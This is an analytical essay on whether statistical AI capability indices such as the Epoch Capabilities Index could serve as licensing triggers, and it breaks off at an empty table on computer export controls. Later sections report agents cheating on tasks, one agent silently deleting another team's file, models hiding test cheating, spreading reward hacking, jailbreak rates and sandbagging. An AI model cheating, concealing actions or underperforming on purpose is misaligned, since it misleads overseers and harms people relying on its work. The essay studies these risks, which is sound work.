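In most of the earlier machine IQs, somebody had to decide how much each ability counted. Statistical indices instead use the results of many models on many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is attractive for a licensing score because no legislator would have to defend a weight of 30% for cyber attack. But people still choose the benchmarks and the test conditions, and some of the estimated numbers act as weights.

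### A method from school exams

Suppose Ana scores 80% on an easy exam and Ben scores 60% on a hard one. If other students took both exams and typically scored 30 points lower on the hard one, Ben is probably the better student. Item response theory turns this reasoning into a formula. It gives each student an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, testing specialists originally developed the theory to compare students who had taken different exams.

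AI models have the same problem. Few of them have results on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to be informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the theory by treating a whole benchmark roughly as a school tester would treat one question. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product. The formula is:

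expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected score is 59% on WeirdML (0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37) and 72% on ARC-AGI (0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97). A model would have to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

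### Fixing the scale

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so they have to be estimated together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program started every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusted the numbers to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.

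The results alone can't determine the scale, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore assigns fixed scores to two models, 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. So if new results showed that GPT-5 was stronger than Epoch AI had thought, its score would stay at 150 and every other model above 130 would lose points.

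The method changed on 4 November 2026, when Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced the single best estimate of each number with a range of plausible values. A model's published score is now the average of its range. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, but it doesn't use a model's release date, developer or training compute.

### Slopes that act as weights

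A benchmark with a steeper slope counts for more. Suppose a model has only two results, about 50% on ARC-AGI and about 50% on WeirdML. Under the older least-squares method, one more percentage point on ARC-AGI raises its estimated capability by about 0.17 points, while one more on WeirdML raises it by about 0.06. The ratio between these effects, 2.6, is the ratio of the two slopes. This weighting is defensible because a steeper benchmark gives more precise information about capability, but it does not measure whether abstract puzzles matter more to public safety than machine-learning tasks do.

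These weights also differ from model to model. At a capability of about 164, a model should get 98% on ARC-AGI, where the curve is nearly flat, and 82% on WeirdML, where it is still rising. An extra point on WeirdML then counts almost three times as much as an extra point on ARC-AGI, whereas for the weaker model the ARC-AGI point counted more. A legislature that wanted to write the weights into a statute would need a separate list for each level of capability.

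The November change altered the weights again. The new method assumes that errors shrink as expected scores approach 0% or 100%, so results near those limits have more influence than before. It also can't handle a perfect score, so Epoch AI changes 100% to 99.9%. On the ARC-AGI curve, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability of 178 and a score of 99% to one of 167. If a perfect score were a model's only result, replacing it with 99% instead of 99.9% would therefore lower the model's estimated capability by 11 points. Real models have other results that steady the estimate, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported within two weeks of the change that the choice still matters.

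### Which benchmarks get in

The paper used 38 benchmarks. The public index had 39 in Epoch AI's early data release and later 41. Its *Included benchmarks* list now has 59, with scores for 264 models. At least seven of the 59 are mathematics tests, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately, while only Cybench and ExploitBench are recognisably about hacking. The list also includes chess puzzles, creative writing and SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February.

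The number of tests in each subject affects the score because the fit treats their errors as independent. If a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, the fit counts each additional mathematics benchmark as separate evidence of higher capability, even though all of them reflect the same strength. Estimating slopes doesn't prevent this. The problem is the same as with three cyber tests and one biology test, but harder to see.

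Epoch AI's separate scores by subject show that the choice of benchmarks can change which model crosses a threshold. Its page *Alexander Barry*, which lists work by the researcher who leads the index, reported general scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra had 164 and Fable had 167. A legal threshold of 165 would have covered only Astra under the general index and only Fable under the software index. The differences are small enough to be partly noise, but the law would still treat the two models differently.

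The general list had too few cyberattack benchmarks to produce a usable score, so Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted the whole model, as its *Domain-specific ECI* describes. Some models now have a cyber score but no general one, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from the family whose hacking abilities prompted the American executive order. Epoch AI also scales all the subject scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether hacking has improved faster than everything else.

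### Which results count

Adjusting each result involves further choices. Guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch AI rescales the results to make 25% count as zero. It also adjusts for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest score a model could fairly reach was 57%. A raw score of 40% therefore becomes 40/57, or 70%. The correction seems reasonable, but it depends on somebody finding the errors. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of four newly reviewed benchmarks, one passed and three were graded as flawed. Four other benchmarks provided too little information for a verdict.

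Models also have settings, such as how long they may reason before answering. In its early data, Epoch AI scored these settings separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 in its ordinary mode and 142.5 with extended thinking, so a threshold of 140 would have separated two settings of the same model. More reasoning didn't always raise the score, as GPT-5 scored 150 on medium effort and 149.6 on high.

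The current index gives each model one score, based on its best result on each benchmark across all settings. This makes sense for a test of danger, because a criminal would also choose the best setting. However, the composite may describe a combination of settings that no user runs at once. Taking the best of several noisy results also raises scores, as private testing did on Chatbot Arena, and it favours models that testers have tried in more ways.

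Missing results also require a rule. A model used to qualify with any four benchmark scores. Under the Bayesian method, at least four must lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling, because results outside that range are not very informative. For subject scores, Epoch AI once required any two benchmark results but now requires two between 5% and 95%. These rules are sensible for a research group, which can leave a model unranked. An agency couldn't do that with a model that gets nearly everything right, and would have to find harder tests or decide without a score.

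Developers supply some of the results and may publish only the favorable ones. To counter this, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. It also warns that developers can train models for particular benchmarks, and that the makers of downloadable models may do this more aggressively. If a model has been trained for most of the tests, a statistical fit can't easily separate the effect of that training from ability.

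### When an old model gets a new score

Because model scores and benchmark difficulties are estimated together, a new result for one model can change the scores of others. Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since almost every model still scored near zero on them. When stronger models start to succeed, refitting changes the estimated difficulty and therefore how much credit earlier models get for their results.

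Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 in mid-September to 166 in late October, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with it. Anthropic had not released a new version under that name. Benchmark results for Fable 5.1 or for other models could have caused the change. It hardly matters for research, because two points are about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the best models. But if the legal threshold had been 165, Anthropic would have had to get a licence for a product already on the market.

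Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November, a week after the change of method. Its eight-point lead over Fable 5.1's October score may therefore partly reflect the new method.

An agency could freeze the difficulties and slopes on a fixed date and estimate only the capabilities of new models. Epoch AI already does something similar when it calculates its mathematics and software scores. Frozen values would give developers a stable target, but they would gradually describe the tests less accurately. If the answers to a benchmark leaked, for example, the frozen difficulty would be too high, and every model that had seen the answers would score too high. The agency would also have to link new benchmarks to the old scale, and its choice of linking models would affect the result.

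### How precise is a score?

Every published score comes with a 90% interval. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A model with this result would fall below a threshold of 155, although its true score could easily be higher than that. The interval is almost seven points wide, which is about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

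The uncertainty tends to be greatest for the strongest models. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online essay, shows this with a simplified model of the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A result of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a result of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The margin is wider at 95% because the curve is so flat there that a large difference in capability produces a small difference in results. The exact curves, according to the essay, depend on simplified assumptions. Still, the uncertainty is a problem for licensing, which mostly concerns the strongest models. Harder benchmarks would reduce the uncertainty until models mastered those too.

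Under the Bayesian method, an agency could calculate the probability that a model is above the threshold. Suppose a model scores 155, the threshold is 157, and the plausible values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that the model is really above the threshold is 16%. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that is enough to require a licence. If they thought a miss was much worse than a false alarm, they might well require one, which would in effect move the trigger below 157.

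Even this probability reflects only some of the uncertainty. The intervals cover uncertainty within the chosen formula and the available results, but not the possibility that another reasonable list of benchmarks would have given a different answer. The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed by definition.

### Ten points at the bottom and ten at the top

Epoch AI calls its scale linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 100 to 110. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. METR, a research group, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. When the index began, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of this horizon. Ten points would then mean tasks four times as long, and a rise from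 one hour to four is not obviously equal to a rise from 16 hours to 64.

The equal steps come from the choice of formula. Take a second scale on which capability doubles for every five ECI points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1. A model with an ECI of 140 is at 4, and GPT-5, at 150, is at 16. If c is capability and d is difficulty on this scale, and k is an adjusted slope, the formula becomes:

expected score = cᵏ / (cᵏ + dᵏ)

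Both scales predict exactly the same result for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could show which scale is right. Yet the steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 are equal on the first scale, while on the second the later step is four times as large (12 against 3). *General capability* makes the same point by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

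A simple licensing threshold can be converted to a new scale and still cover the same models. The same is true of separate thresholds for each hazard, but not of rules based on the size of a step. A law that required a new licence whenever a model gained ten points over its predecessor would treat the two steps equally only because Epoch AI had picked the first formula.

### One ability or several?

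The index assumes that a single number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose the assumption for simplicity. It still works better than one might expect. The predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. The estimated capabilities also predicted METR's time horizons with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data.

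Simple comparisons also show a strong common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model that did well in one subject usually did well in the others.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A licensing agency would mostly compare recent models with one another, and benchmarks could agree much less about those.

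Principal components analysis supports a more cautious conclusion. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in results, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. Before the analysis, the researcher filled in missing results using those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

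A second, much smaller component gave high weights to tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The researcher couldn't name this combination until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant compared with random data, but later evidence supports it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that Claude models had consistently done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than expected from their general scores, although the gap in mathematics may be closing.

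Epoch AI calls the two explanations for the common factor "deep" and "contingent". In the deep version, one underlying ability drives all the results, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent version, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark results look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent version, and the large sums developers spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

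The difference matters for a licence. If one underlying ability drives all the others, a developer can't easily build a model that is weak in general but superb at hacking, and a general score is a fair warning sign. But if the abilities rise together only because of what customers buy, a developer with other customers, such as an intelligence service, could break the pattern. A licensing rule might also help break it by giving developers a reason to keep scores low. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

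The limits of a single number are clearer when people are included in the comparison. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI therefore fitted a version of the index with four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). They included nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts. The best models were above every human level in scientific knowledge but below the experts in fluid intelligence.

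The four-ability version predicted held-out results far better than a single scale did. But the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, and the fitting procedure couldn't settle on one solution without extra assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and favored solutions that placed each new model in a family above the last one. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. The version that converged was compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once failed to converge.

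An agency that adopted four scores would see more of a model's profile, but it would then need four thresholds or a rule for combining the scores, so it would again face an explicit choice about weights.

### Anthropic's private index

Anthropic has its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online reference page, traces it to the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to *Epoch AI*, a page from the same collection, Anthropic copied Epoch AI's software and added its own tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

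The private benchmarks are useful because other developers can't train on them and Anthropic can add harder ones as soon as its models master the old ones. But few models have results on both the internal and the public tests, so the link between the two sets is weak, and Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's score would therefore not show whether a model had crossed a legal threshold of 170 on the public index. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation without the internal results.

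A company can still use such an index to follow its own progress. Ho and colleagues hoped their method would reveal sudden accelerations, which some researchers expect if AI systems begin to automate AI research. The simplest test is a slope ratio, which divides the rate of progress after some date, the breakpoint, by the rate before it. In Epoch AI's public data, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with a breakpoint in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.9.

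The ratio depends on the breakpoint. Suppose a company's best models score 100, 106, 112, 118 and 132 in five successive years. If the breakpoint is the second year, progress goes from 6 points a year to 8.7, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio is 1.7 with the third year and 2.3 with the fourth, so an analyst could choose the breakpoint to play down the acceleration or exaggerate it. A program can search for the date that fits best, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account of the paper, notes that its method assumes a single break, whereas real progress may speed up gradually.

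The slope ratio also depends on the formula behind the scale. Moving the two anchor models would leave the ratio unchanged, because both rates would change by the same factor, but using the scale that doubles every five ECI points would change it. On that scale, a steady rise of ten ECI points a year becomes an acceleration, with each year's gain four times as large as the last.

Comparing several measures offers some protection. Growth in METR's time horizon, which doesn't depend on Epoch AI's formula, also sped up in 2024, though by only 40% and in October instead of April. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it had examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. That explanation relied on knowing how developers had changed their training. A slope ratio of 1.9 could result from human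 researchers finding a better method or from AI systems starting to improve their successors, and a regulator would probably want to respond to those two cases very differently.

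## Does a general score predict the dangers that licensing is meant to control?

Even a score based on sound benchmarks and careful statistics can be a poor reason to demand a licence. The score must also predict results outside the test, a property that psychologists call predictive validity and that the early machine IQs mostly lacked. To check for it, an AI agency would ideally compare models' general scores with the damage people later did with those models.

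Nobody has good data for that comparison. In late October 2026, Lambert (2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). But a disclosed vulnerability is not an attack, and a rise in disclosures may partly reflect defenders finding weaknesses. Earlier that month, Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model with strong hacking abilities, although it had been out for more than a month. Researchers therefore compare general scores with tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, which are only stand-ins for harm.

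A general score is useful as a trigger only if it predicts the hazard better than cheaper or more direct measures. Suppose an agency can test a model's hacking ability in a week for $50,000. A general score that needs results from dozens of benchmarks would have to add information that the hacking test missed. Newer models are also usually more capable, so a score isn't worth calculating unless it predicts the hazard better than the model's release date, which is free to look up.

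### Hazardous knowledge in 2024

The best early evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined how many so-called safety benchmarks really measured general ability. The study collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used principal components analysis to give each model a capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

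Next, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge that could help an attacker. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. The published figures have minus signs because the paper treats hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. So in 2024 a general score predicted a model's knowledge of weapons well, though training compute did about as well.

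The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a Llama model with 70 billion and some larger ones. A tiny model does worse on every subject, which raises every correlation, so the link could be much weaker among large models alone. The questions also tested knowledge, and a model that can answer questions about a pathogen may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

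The general score predicted a model's knowledge far better than it predicted whether the model would disclose it. "Safetywashing" included three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Resistance to them had correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 with general ability, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. They were also more likely to repeat the answer the user seemed to prefer (a correlation of 0.67).

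### When every score rises with time

A general capability score can correlate strongly with a dangerous capability just because both rise over time. Suppose three models from 2023 score 20, 22 and 24 on a general index and 12, 10 and 12 on a hacking test. Three models from 2026 score 60, 62 and 64 on the index and 52, 50 and 52 on the hacking test. Across all six, the index explains 99% of the variation in hacking scores (an R² of 0.99), but release year alone would explain about as much. Within each year the correlation is zero, so the index wouldn't help an official decide which of the three 2026 models needs a licence.

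Correlations in real data may have the same weakness, including the ECI's R² of 0.85 with METR's time horizons. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistician who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, reports an even higher R², above 0.99, between Anthropic's private version of the index and the logarithm of the 50% time horizon, using scores read off a published chart. But both measures have risen steeply over the years, and the post doesn't compare the index with release dates.

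The post also makes forecasts, which are a better test than a fit to old results. It predicts that Claude Opus 4.7 will succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 18.8 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview on tasks that take 40.3 hours. METR would struggle to check the second figure, since its longest task took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. The forecasts for an 80% success rate, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, are easier to check. Even if all four forecasts were right, they would show that one measure of ability predicts another, but not that it predicts harm.

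Capability measures that have risen together can later diverge. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hadn't focused on. The evidence is limited because WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that the three faster measures, which include the ECI, mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have trained hard. Laboratory biology is much harder to check automatically, so a general index could rise much faster than biological danger, or more slowly if developers changed their priorities.

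A shared trend is still useful for planning. If every model above a certain general score has also passed a difficult hacking test, an agency can expect the next generation to pass it too, and hire testers in time. But the trend is little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

### Three months behind, or seven?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a rough check. If general ability predicted hacking well, an open-weight model that trailed the best closed models by three months overall should trail them by about three months at hacking.

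At first sight, a general score doesn't predict these dangers, because open-weight models seemed further behind on cyber than on general capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general index on which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was where closed models had been on cyber six to seven months before.

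However, the two estimates use different indices and different models, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, after the cyber estimate. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka puts Kimi's lag at 64 days on the day its weights came out, and the lag then grew by a day every day, even though neither Kimi nor its rival had changed.

Epoch AI's own general gap, which averaged four months in the first part of 2026, is a fairer comparison for the cyber gap. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gets almost the same figure, 4.4 months, from METR's time horizons. That leaves a difference of two or three months between the general and cyber gaps, and another estimate makes even this uncertain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests on two earlier open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight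 Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

General scores probably overstate how well open-weight models can hack, though not by much. In a licensing system, that would tend to produce false alarms. A developer might need a licence for a model whose general score had crossed the threshold, even though its hacking ability was still a few months short of the level the law was meant to control.

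Individual tests can disagree even within cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 came out in August, so GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months on this test.

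### Models that a general score leaves out

A general score is most likely to miss a dangerous model when the model is much better at one dangerous task than its general rank suggests. This could be true of a small model trained only on hacking or virology, or of a tool that isn't a language model. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and can't attempt chess puzzles or office work, so it has no general score. Such tools are central to modern biology. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists acknowledge using specialised AI tools like AlphaFold slightly more than language models.

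That is evidence of usefulness, not danger, and it is hard to find public results showing a small or specialised model beating the leaders at a hazardous task. The available biology results mostly fit the general pattern. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. Concern about specialised models therefore rests more on how easily someone could build one than on known examples.

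### Similar models, different conduct

Some of the dangers that licensing proposals address, such as loss of control, depend on what a model does without being asked, which a capability score doesn't measure. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

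The table shows some of the results, including several that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
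| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Astra, Fable 5.2 and Neon rank close together near the top of general rankings, yet Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra. Across the wider field, general ability and good conduct may go together, since OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places and several open-weight models did badly. If so, a licensing trigger set at a high general score would mostly cover the models that cheat least. Officials might still want to cover them, because a rare cheat by a very capable model can do more damage than frequent cheating by a weak one.

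AISI found smaller differences in July, when it checked five models for cheating on cyber tests. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, so the order of the OpenAI models could be due to chance. But Mythos Preview, whose hacking had alarmed Washington, had the lowest rate. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on a model's particular training methods, not just on its capability.

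Cheating can also distort the capability score. Some of the models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task, so AISI had staff review the runs by hand to keep such successes out of its published results. Asking the models wouldn't have been enough, because most wouldn't admit to cheating (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

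Conduct also varies with circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. An agency that tested one agent at a time could therefore approve a model whose conduct would change once a customer ran a team of them.

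### What changes between test and use

A capability score describes a model under test conditions, and an attacker can change most of those conditions, including the tools the model has. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, says that a model with internet access and other tools will perform differently on the same test from a model without them. It also warns that people can combine models, for instance one that has good ideas with one that is good at carrying them out. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that testing a model in isolation "materially understates" the risk, and favors scoring the whole system, including its tools and how freely it can act. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services, so it benefits from alarm about attacks, but its point about tools agrees with the Forum's.

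The amount a test spends on computing matters just as much. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the weaknesses and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each in computing. An attacker could have used them to steal files and passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. A test that stopped at $100 per task might have recorded a failure for the same model.

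Repeated attempts can also make up for lower ability. Suppose a strong model succeeds at an attack half the time, and a weak one succeeds 5% of the time but costs a fiftieth as much per attempt. An attacker can try the weak model 50 times for the price of one attempt with the strong one. If the attempts are independent and failures don't harm the attacker, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model may fail for the same reason every time, and a failed attack may alert the victim. But any forecast of harm should still account for price. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's work, says that open-weight models are much cheaper to run than older closed systems with similar cyber abilities.

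Two models with the same ability can pose different dangers if their safeguards and access rules differ. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, which is a reason for caution about this comparison, but SaferAI similarly found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Two models with nearly equal results on the exploit test therefore had very different users.

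Small differences between safeguards grow when attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan reports that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is about 25% for Astra and 47% for Neon. Companies can block users who keep trying, but nobody can do so once a model is running on a criminal's own computer.

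### When a low score is reassuring

A general score may be better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. Suppose results on a biology hazard test average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, their correlation with general scores is 0.86, and both follow bell curves. Experts consider a model dangerous at 80. A model with an average general score has an expected biology result of 50, with a standard deviation of about 10, so its chance of reaching 80 is roughly 1 in 600. A model whose general score is one standard deviation above average has an expected result of about 67 and a chance of about 10%. The agency could nearly rule out danger for the first model using its general score alone, but it would need a biology test for the second.

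The calculation fails for any model that doesn't follow the usual pattern, such as one trained specially on virology. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes a stricter comparison, in which a developer can treat a new model as low-risk if it is consistently weaker than an older one that was safe to release without safeguards. This requires good evidence about the older model. If that model was safe only because of its refusals, the comparison would prove little unless the new model had similar protection.

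The developer also has to show that the low score reflects the model's actual ability. Testers must give both models the same prompts and tools, and check that the new one isn't refusing questions or deliberately underperforming. They should leave a margin for better prompts and tools that people may discover after release, or set a date for a new test. Some new abilities need separate tests whatever the general score. For example, a model that can watch a video of a laboratory procedure and correct a novice's mistakes may be dangerous even if it does poorly at mathematics.

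When a model is close to a danger level, the Forum recommends more direct evidence. One kind of test covers the specific skills that experts think limit attackers, such as laboratory technique. Another simulates much of an attack, for instance by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary resources. These trials are slow and expensive, so it would make little sense to run them on every weak model, and a general score could help decide which models to test.

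The leading companies already keep the two kinds of evidence apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities separately. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card also includes OpenAI's own variant of the ECI. Testers can use the general score to check the specific results. If a model's cyber result is far below what its general score predicts, the model may be weak at hacking, but it may also have refused the tasks, lacked the right tools or underperformed on purpose. Testers should repeat the test before they believe the result.

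## What happened when computing power triggered legal duties?

Since 1991, American exporters have had to calculate a performance number for powerful computers to find out whether they need a licence to sell them abroad. This is the closest precedent for a licensing score, because the original number combined several features of a machine by a fixed formula and the law attached a duty to the result. Recent AI laws instead use training compute, a single measurement that needs no weighting, but they have run into some of the same problems.

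### A rating for every computer

The original rating, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). "Theoretical" meant that the rating described the most the hardware could do, not how fast it ran any real program.

The calculation started with the number of operations each processor could perform per second. It multiplied that rate by 1/3 + b/96, where b was the length of the numbers in bits. Operations on 64-bit numbers, the usual length in scientific work, therefore counted in full, and operations on 32-bit numbers counted for two thirds. The formula then added the processors' adjusted rates together. If the processors shared memory, each one after the first normally counted for three quarters, so two processors of 1,000 MTOPS each made a computer of 1,750 MTOPS.

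*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, traces how the limit changed. From 1996, the limit depended on the buyer's country, and the later rows show the limits for countries such as China and Russia.

| Year of rule or announcement | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
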